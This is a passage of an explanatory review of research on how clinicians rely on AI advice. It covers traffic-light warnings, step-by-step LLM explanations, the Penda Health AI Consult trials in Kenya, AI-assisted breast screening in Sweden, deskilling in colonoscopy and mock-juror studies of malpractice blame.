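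Accountability that researchers imposed had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same pattern among students. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, so this doesn't prove that increasing a physician's sense of accountability would make her more careful. The pilots' results do fit those of Liu and Wu's full-responsibility group, in which a statement about responsibility made no difference to people who probably felt responsible already.

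The way researchers impose accountability may matter as well. Wilkins points out in a 2019 thesis that an authority figure was present in earlier studies. An on-screen sentence about accountability does not give people the same reason to check as expecting to explain their mistakes to someone in the room. The physicians in Liu and Wu's study didn't have to explain a diagnosis to anyone, and no patient could be harmed. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which emphasizing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help them either, but replacing each candidate's single overall score with ratings on several factors did.

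Accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who anticipate what a third party wants may make worse decisions. Suppose a hospital asks physicians to justify every override of the AI but never asks why they accepted its advice. A physician who wants to avoid trouble will then accept advice she doubts. Reviewing some accepted recommendations as well would give her a reason to aim for accuracy rather than just agree with the AI.

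### A traffic light for each recommendation

Physicians can check advice selectively only if they have some sign of which recommendations are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint by Qazi's group, tested one such sign with 72 physicians trained to use LLMs. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

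The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard set of test questions, along with an accuracy rating and a green, yellow or red light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and lights by averaging the results from three LLMs of different families. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings helped only in the three flawed cases, the gain was about 15 points in each of them.

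The researchers wrote their analysis plan before the trial began, so their result is easier to trust than Liu and Wu's. But both parts of the warning appeared together, so the trial can't show which part helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't tell the physician which recommendations to doubt. A high figure would also have been misleading here, because half of the recommendations were wrong.

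Everyone in the trial received flawed advice, so the trial does not show how much of the harm the warnings prevented. Subtracting 7.6 from the 14 points that physicians lost in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* would not show this either, because the two studies involved different physicians and different models.

How well such a light works in a hospital depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and the light turns red for 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, and green for the rest. Two-thirds of the red recommendations would then be wrong, compared with about 5% of the green ones. A physician with little time could check just the 24 red ones and leave only 4 of the 20 errors unchecked.

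If the models make many of the same mistakes, the light might turn red for only 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Of the 84 green ones, 12, or about 14%, would be wrong. That is lower than the 20% error rate without a light, but a physician who stops checking green recommendations could follow more wrong advice than before.

The trial may have made the models look better at catching errors than they are. People planted the errors, so the other three LLMs had no particular reason to make the same ones. An LLM's own mistakes may come from a misleading case description or a gap in the medical literature, and either could lead the other models to make the same mistake. Testing the traffic light on errors that ChatGPT made by itself would show how much this matters. Clinicians in Kenya have used traffic-light alerts with real patients.

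### Step-by-step explanations

Physicians often ask for an explanation of the AI's advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for presenting GPT-4's advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw the advice in one of the three formats, with any errors left uncorrected.

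| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. These figures reflect both the format of the answers and GPT-4's accuracy, because asking for a different format also changed how often it was right. The step-by-step group saw a right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, and the group shown a single unexplained diagnosis saw a right one in 15 of the 20. One more right diagnosis in 20 would normally raise a group's accuracy by at most 5 points, so it probably can't explain the whole 7.2-point difference between these groups.

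The difference between step-by-step reasoning and the list of five is harder to interpret. GPT-4's first choice was right in only 13 cases when it produced a list, and three fewer right recommendations could explain the whole 9.7-point difference. But the right diagnosis was on the list in 16 cases, so radiologists may also have had trouble picking it out.

The step-by-step explanations were slightly shorter than the lists, so longer text alone doesn't explain the result. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of both GPT-4's texts and the radiologists' answers, the gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI fell to 4.6 points. This figure may be too low. If an explanation helps by making radiologists spend more time on a case, adjusting for time removes part of the benefit.

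In one of the cases, a 59-year-old woman has pain in an eye that has been blind for years, with a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. Surgeons remove the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly concludes that she has a melanoma of the eye that has spread. But under the heading "Pathological Confirmation" it mentions only the removal of the eye, and the case description gives no laboratory result. A radiologist who compares this step with the description can see that the diagnosis is unconfirmed. A radiologist shown only the diagnosis would have no such claim to check. The list of five diagnoses for the same patient looks thorough but leaves out melanoma.

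LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, says that step-by-step explanations can make the AI's assumptions visible, while short answers and bare lists can encourage misplaced confidence. That fits the melanoma case, but seeing an assumption helps a physician only if she can tell that it is wrong.

### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation helps a physician detect errors if it looks worse to her when the advice is wrong than when it is right. If wrong advice comes with equally convincing reasons, the explanation can only persuade her. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and a specialist and a non-specialist judge whether its explanations seem sound:

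| Reader | Seems sound when advice is right | Seems sound when advice is wrong | Advice is right if explanation seems sound | Advice is right if explanation seems flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Non-specialist | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. The specialist finds the explanation convincing for 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, so 90% of the recommendations that she finds convincing are right. For the non-specialist, the advice is right 80% of the time whether or not she finds the explanation convincing. The explanation therefore doesn't help her tell right advice from wrong, though it may still make her more confident.

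RT Medical describes a study that Taehee Lee and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers interpreted chest images with help from an LLM. When the LLM gave a wrong diagnosis with a well-written explanation, readers who specialized in that kind of imaging resisted the diagnosis, while the others tended to go along with it. Whether consulting the LLM helped a reader also depended on how confident it sounded. Explanations and stated confidence can serve as warnings only if they are usually weaker when the advice is wrong.

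Some AI errors are much easier to spot than others. A physician can check the claim "there is a mass in the left lung" against the scan. She can also notice when the AI has overlooked something she knows, for example if it recommends an antibiotic and lists the patient's age, weight and kidney function but not the patient's penicillin allergy.

An explanation is harder to challenge when every statement in it is true. An AI might say that a man has pneumonia because he has a cough, a fever and a shadow on his chest X-ray. All of this can be true even if the pneumonia was caused by a tumour blocking his airway. The physician has to think of the tumour herself, and she may be less likely to do so because the explanation makes the case look settled. Asking the AI what evidence would count against its diagnosis might help more than asking for further reasons in favour.

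Researchers can miss this problem if they test explanations only with correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians were most accurate when the advice came from an AI and included supporting marks on the image. The study tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. But every recommendation was correct, so marks that persuaded physicians to accept any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same result.

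*Fool Me Once?* (2024) set out to test written explanations, maps that highlight the important parts of an image, and both together, in a setting where the AI and its explanations could each be wrong. That design is better because a diagnosis and its explanation can be wrong separately. The AI may give the right diagnosis for a bad reason, as in GPT-4's claim of confirmation, and a physician who notices the bad reason might then reject the diagnosis.

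### Reasoning with sources and tools

Some newer AI systems decide for themselves when to search the literature, analyse part of an image or use a calculator. Researchers call these systems "agentic". In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three US physicians compared the outputs of OpenAI's o3 model with and without these tools on 315 cases. The physicians did not know which version had produced each output.

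In one case, a young woman with asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. The agentic version also first chose adenosine, then identified the asthma, found a guideline that warns against adenosine for such patients, and switched to another drug. A physician can check this reasoning against the patient's record and the guideline.

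Physicians preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases (84%), most often because it cited guidelines or other literature. However, it gave a right answer in only 34.9% of the cases, about 110, even though it could give up to five answers per case. So in at least 155 of the 265 cases, the reasoning they preferred led only to wrong answers. Physicians may have only thought this reasoning was better than the alternative, so their preference doesn't prove that they believed it.

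The physicians also ranked the final answers of both versions and of GPT-4o, an older model, by how willing they would be to adopt them. These rankings are closer to a measure of trust than of reliance because the physicians made no decisions of their own, although Yan and colleagues treat them as a measure of reliance. The agentic answer was wrong in 49 of the 154 cases where physicians ranked it first.

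Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first. This happened with 23.9% of the agentic version's wrong answers and 27.4% of those from the version without tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so some of this apparent over-reliance was unavoidable.

Another result, which looks much more impressive, can overstate how often physicians distrusted correct answers. Physicians failed to rank a right answer first in 4.6% of cases when it came from the agentic version and in 52.9% when it came from the version without tools. If both versions were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as a correct answer that physicians distrusted. Letting physicians accept or reject each answer separately would have avoided this.

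Physicians caught some errors in the agentic version's reasoning. They rejected it in 50 cases, including 15 where it had found relevant evidence but applied it wrongly. A visible source gives physicians something to check, if they read it. In another 21 of the 50 cases, they rejected the reasoning for going round in circles or overthinking, and they complained that such reasoning took too long to read.

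## Studies of AI tools in working clinics

In a working clinic, researchers can measure whether patients recover and whether clinicians act on an AI's advice while other patients are waiting. In a randomized trial in Kenya, an LLM that checked patient records improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly help patients recover, and clinicians often did not act on its good advice. AI has had clearer benefits in Swedish breast screening, where it took over part of the radiologists' reading.

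### A trial with 9,691 patients

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians, diagnose and treat most of the patients, often with no senior colleague to ask. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an LLM called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

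AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and gives advice without being asked. As the officer fills in the patient's record, the program sends what she has written to the LLM, without the patient's name. It then shows a green light if the LLM found no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The advice therefore appears after the officer has written something down, much as in a two-step workflow. She could ignore the advice, and according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, she remained responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral.

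The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the AI.

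The likely reason is that the two groups saw their patients in different clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, officers with the AI saw 90 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 585. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group that treats more of them will have more failures whatever the AI does. The adjustment deals with this by taking account of differences between clinics, and between individual officers. An invented example with two clinics shows how the result can flip:

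| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 112 of 3,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 124 of 5,000 (2.5%) |

In this example, the AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic that sees sicker people.

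The adjusted figure is the better estimate of AI Consult's effect, but it does not establish a benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Preventing a quarter of all failures would still be well worthwhile, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that small. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital, too few to show whether the tool made a difference. Detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

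The officers' notes improved. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the trial found no clear change in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or drugs for malaria, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care, since the LLM receives only the record and an officer can address its feedback by writing more.

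Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in the University of Birmingham's account. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, so even much better reasoning changes few outcomes. For example, a child with a cold recovers whether or not the officer prescribes a needless antibiotic. Not prescribing it is better medicine, but it doesn't change the number of treatment failures counted after two weeks.

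### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what officers did about them.

| Panel's rating of the AI's advice | Alerts | Officer's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Did not follow | 232 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | |

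The advice was good or mostly good in 918 cases. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

This looks like severe under-reliance, the rejection of right advice, but the rate depends on how one counts the 573 partial responses. If following part of the advice counts as accepting it, officers rejected between 150 and 232 of the 918 good recommendations, or 16% to 25%. If only full compliance counts, they fell short on between 723 and 805 of them, or 79% to 88%. (Each figure is a range because the totals don't reveal how officers responded to the other 82 recommendations.)

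At least 289 of the 716 responses that the panel judged unjustified must have been partial, because there were only 427 refusals and full acceptances in total. A partial response can leave out the part of the advice that matters. For example, if an alert about a feverish child recommends measuring her oxygen level and sending her to hospital, an officer might measure the oxygen, find it low and still keep her at the clinic.

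The red alerts also differ in importance. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda set AI Consult to show red when vital signs were missing from the record. An officer who ignored a red alert may therefore have left a temperature blank or prescribed a dangerous drug, and the total of 716 does not separate the two cases.

The review also doesn't explain why officers left advice unused. An officer may disagree with the LLM, be in a hurry, or know something the record leaves out, such as that the patient can't pay for the test. In a survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained that AI Consult showed red for injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Such a patient may well need an injection, so ignoring that alert would be reasonable. Reviewers working from the record can recognise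 such a reason only if the officer wrote it down.

The results may not apply to physicians either. Physicians have more training, which could make them better at spotting bad advice or more inclined to dismiss good advice. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its figures don't measure how often officers made mistakes when the light was green.

### When clinicians had to ask for advice

The first version of Penda's AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. They also interviewed staff and followed the steps of a consultation to see where clinicians turned to the tool.

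Clinicians first had to decide whether to consult the tool, and might not press the button if a case looked familiar. Some used it mainly for complex or unclear cases, and others to confirm what they had already decided. Such selective use, though it seems a sensible way to save time, fails when the clinician is confidently wrong. An officer who mistakes early meningitis for flu doesn't think the case is unclear, so she has no reason to ask. For this reason, Obong'o and colleagues recommend that developers look for alternatives to a button. The second version of AI Consult runs automatically.

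Clinicians mostly liked the advice. One said it saved walking "from room to room to consult a colleague". Their complaints were largely about the LLM's lack of local knowledge. It recommended drugs that Kenyan pharmacies don't sell and tests that the clinics don't usually do, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians also wanted short answers, choosing the summary option in 61% of requests and the comprehensive one in only 15%.

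Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated fewer than a third. But they often didn't act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians asked for the comprehensive answer. In 917 of these visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing in the record as a result. Some of that advice may have confirmed what the clinician had already written, and the clinician could still have appreciated the second opinion.

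The same review measured how often clinicians over-relied on an LLM's errors with real patients, which few studies have done. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, so the over-reliance rate was 22% for full adoption alone and 58% with partial adoption included. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

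By comparison, the reviewers found safety concerns in the clinician's initial notes for 547 visits, but the AI had helped remove a risk in only 118. Agweyu and colleagues describe this as asymmetric adoption of harmful and beneficial advice. These figures don't quite establish that clinicians take up bad advice more readily than good. Reviewers inferred adoption from the final record, so if a clinician had already planned to give an unsuitable drug and the LLM recommended the same one, she would appear to have followed its advice. Removing a risk also takes more steps, because the LLM has to detect the problem and the clinician then has to change her plan.

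Some of the LLM's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to catch. It read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though such readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. An unsuitable drug that treats the right disease is harder to notice, and inappropriate medication was the most common kind of harmful advice.

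### Coaching and red lights

The second version of AI Consult made advice much harder to overlook, because a red alert opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. About half of the 106 clinicians had the tool. For the other half, the program ran invisibly and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Seeing the alerts made little difference at first, and both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red light still on.

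Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work and found several obstacles unrelated to trust. The program often replied too slowly. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, so warnings about the prescription came too late. In earlier tests, clinicians were uncomfortable taking back a plan they had just explained to the patient.

Penda's engineers made the tool faster. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained what it was good and bad at and coached other clinicians every week. Managers also told each clinician how often she left a red light on and how she compared with her peers. The share of visits that ended with a red light still on fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

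Errors fell as well, in the judgment of physicians who rated the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. In absolute terms, the later treatment figure means that physicians saw a treatment error in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. Both shares are high, but the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either share.

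The improvement may have come from the coaching, from the faster program that arrived at about the same time, or from the month clinicians had had to get used to the tool. Penda could have separated the effect of coaching from the other two by coaching clinicians in only half of the clinics.

A clinician whose manager counts her red lights can also turn one off either by stopping an unnecessary antibiotic or by adding a sentence to the record that makes it look necessary. The physicians who rated the visits read the same records, so they could not fully guard against this. Patients' own reports were less encouraging. Of those who had seen a clinician with the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

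Patients' reports also have problems. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they hoped for. If so, a tool that stops needless prescriptions could improve care but leave some patients less satisfied.

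The study also tested how well the lights tracked errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red light for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. A red light is therefore a good reason to look again, but a clinician who takes green to mean that nothing is wrong will miss many errors, at least by these physicians' standards.

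OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, and employees of OpenAI and Penda wrote it together. The later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, had a stronger design and is the better evidence on whether patients benefit. Its clinicians had no extra incentive to use AI Consult, so it was closer to ordinary use. More coaching might have led them to act on more of the red alerts, but nobody has yet shown that this would have helped more patients recover.

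### An alert that nobody may have seen

Penda's staff filed safety reports on the deaths of two patients in the 2025 study. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level, whose clinician had access to AI Consult. The program produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. This happened early in the first month, when the red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen and the program did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

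Who deserves blame depends partly on what the screen showed, as with the infection score that hid missing laboratory results, although a low oxygen reading should alarm a clinician without any software. A record of acknowledged alerts would help an investigator, but it proves only that someone closed the alert, and a clinician who has closed thirty that day may not have read the last one.

The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The program was running in the background and produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Researchers needed a group without the tool because nobody yet knew whether it worked. Still, a hospital that runs a program this way should decide beforehand whether anyone will look at its most urgent warnings, because if a patient dies, the family may reasonably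 ask why nobody looked.

### Moving work to the AI in breast screening

AI Consult can help a patient only if a clinician changes something in response. In breast screening, AI can also change who reads a scan, which doesn't depend on a clinician accepting its advice. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that these radiologists look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and that there are too few radiologists for the work.

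The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to an arrangement in which an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also gave the radiologists advice while they read.

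This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so a 44% cut leaves 112. Every mammogram still had at least one reader, so only about 12 women in 100 got a second reading.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, reports a later analysis in which the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, or 29% more with the AI. False alarms did not rise significantly.

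Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because screening can find slow tumours that would never have caused trouble. The latest results therefore include interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening and the next one. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI. Chance could explain this difference, but the trial's aim here was to test whether the new arrangement was unacceptably worse than double reading, and it was not. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher with the AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

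The expert panel also notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Treatment works best on such tumours, though some of them might never have grown. The results are good evidence that this arrangement lets one radiologist do much of the work of two without missing more cancers, but they don't show which part of it led radiologists to the extra cancers. A high score may have made them look harder, or the program's advice may have pointed them to spots they would have missed.

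*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, tested in an earlier study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it. The AI could not influence the first two readings, so its agreement with a radiologist was real evidence. But two radiologists still have to read every mammogram, and saving some of those readings is the main attraction of AI for a programme that is short of radiologists.

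The Swedish arrangement also changes who is responsible for a missed cancer. Under double reading, two radiologists have looked at the scan and passed it. With the AI, only one radiologist reads a scan with a score of 7, and she may look less carefully because she knows the score is low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the program used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rules, the other 13% would have had a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 94%, which would have left 6% with a single reader.

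The radiologist is still responsible for her own reading. But the screening programme decided against a second reading, so it should explain that decision to a woman whose cancer a second reader might have caught. A hospital that lets software sort its head scans should likewise explain its decision to do so.

### Keeping a skill with less practice

A radiologist whose programme adopts the Swedish arrangement may read far fewer mammograms, unless the programme also employs fewer radiologists. She may lose skill from reading fewer, or she may learn from the AI. Some evidence from other kinds of work supports each possibility.

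Clinicians in Kenya seemed to learn from AI Consult to avoid mistakes it had flagged in earlier patients. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the tool's first response to at least one part of the record was red, before the clinician could correct it. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, this share fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among those who couldn't, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians who saw the alerts may also have learned to write records in a way that draws fewer red responses, and this measure doesn't distinguish that from making fewer mistakes.

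It also cannot show what would happen if Penda switched the tool off. A clinician may do better on the first attempt because she has learned something, but she may also be relying on the tool to catch her remaining mistakes. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and they note that there is little research on how withdrawing such technology affects the quality of care.

Colonoscopy provides a more direct test. An endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer, and an AI program can mark suspicious spots on the video. Randomized trials have shown that such programs help, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes. But a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised the possibility that endoscopists who get used to the AI become worse at detecting growths without it. Agweyu and colleagues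 cite the study when they warn that relying on AI could erode clinicians' skills.

That study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without the AI, so a fall in detection could have several other explanations. The patients may have changed. If 40% of a centre's patients have growths in one period and 35% in the next, an equally skilled endoscopist will find fewer. The same could happen within a single period if staff save the AI for patients who are more likely to have growths, because the patients examined without it would then have fewer. A busier schedule could also lower detection by giving endoscopists less time for each patient.

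Even a real decline in an endoscopist's performance may not be a loss of skill. After working with a program that draws boxes around growths, she may wait for a box that does not appear. She could still recognise the growth if she searched for it, and might return to normal after a week without the AI. A doctor who has forgotten what a flat growth looks like would need retraining. Patients' growths are missed in both cases, but a hospital would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

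A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the AI for several months, then have all of them examine randomly assigned patients without it. Testing them on the same recorded videos instead would be cheaper and would remove differences between patients, but it would not test how well they move the camera to see behind folds.

Suppose better studies confirm the loss. It would not follow that patients are worse off. Imagine a centre where endoscopists find growths in 30% of patients before they have the AI, 35% with it, and 25% without it once they have grown used to it. If the AI fails on 2% of days, the centre's average is

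0.98 × 35% + 0.02 × 25% = 34.8%

which is still much better than 30%. The patients who come on the bad days do worse than they would have done before, and everyone else does better. This assumes that the AI's benefit lasts. Part of it may come from endoscopists who notice what the AI overlooks, and they need the very skill that they are losing to do so.

A physician who practises a skill less because of AI can certainly keep the task, and she can still owe the patient an explanation if something goes wrong. Whether she deserves blame for doing the task badly depends on whether she could have kept the skill up. An endoscopist who could have practised without the AI but did not has neglected part of her job. If the hospital switched on the AI in every room and filled her schedule, she had little choice. She may not even have noticed her skill declining, because her results with the AI looked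 better than ever.

The hospital is in a better position to notice if endoscopists become worse at finding growths without the AI. It can record how many growths each endoscopist finds with and without the AI, and reserve some examinations for unaided practice. Patients examined without the AI may lose its benefit, so it is better to start by practising on recorded videos. If the hospital knows that its endoscopists now find far fewer growths unaided, it can postpone routine colonoscopies on a day when the AI is down.

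## Experiments on how jurors and the public assign blame

Mock jurors are more likely to rule against a radiologist who missed a bleed if an AI had flagged it. They are less likely to do so if they learn how often the AI's flags are wrong, or if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the flag.

These findings come from experiments with mock jurors because courts have decided few malpractice cases involving AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, and those that go to court take years. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) add in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that a jury's likely verdict matters even when a claim settles, because both sides consider it when they negotiate.

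### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the main experiment on AI flags in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults who, according to 2 Minute Medicine, were aged 18 to 89 and spoke English as their primary language. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

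The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. Anyone who answered "no" sided with the plaintiff, meaning the patient or the family. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for every version:

| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
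|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had correctly flagged what the radiologist missed, the share who sided with the plaintiff was higher than with no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave no clear protection, because the drop in that share from 56.3% to 50.0% could easily be due to chance.

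Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who overrides a flag had a warning that a colleague without AI did not, and she should have looked again. But participants knew that this flag was right and were not told about the false flags she had correctly rejected. Radiologists faced a similar problem long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors have been shown an abnormality, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A correct flag makes this harder, because the AI did find the abnormality at the time.

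### What an error rate tells a juror

Telling participants that half of the AI's flags are wrong reduced the share siding with the plaintiff over the missed bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%, which removed the AI penalty. For the missed cancer, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, a drop that chance could explain with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that the two cases may differ because of how severe participants thought the disease and its outcome were.

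They also suggest that reminding people of the AI's imperfection makes them more forgiving of human error. That explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable AI missed the bleed too, the bleed must have been hard to see. Telling another group that 20% of the AI's all-clears are wrong would help decide between these explanations. That group should be at least as lenient as the group told 1% if a reminder of imperfection is enough, but less lenient if participants are judging how hard the bleed was to see.

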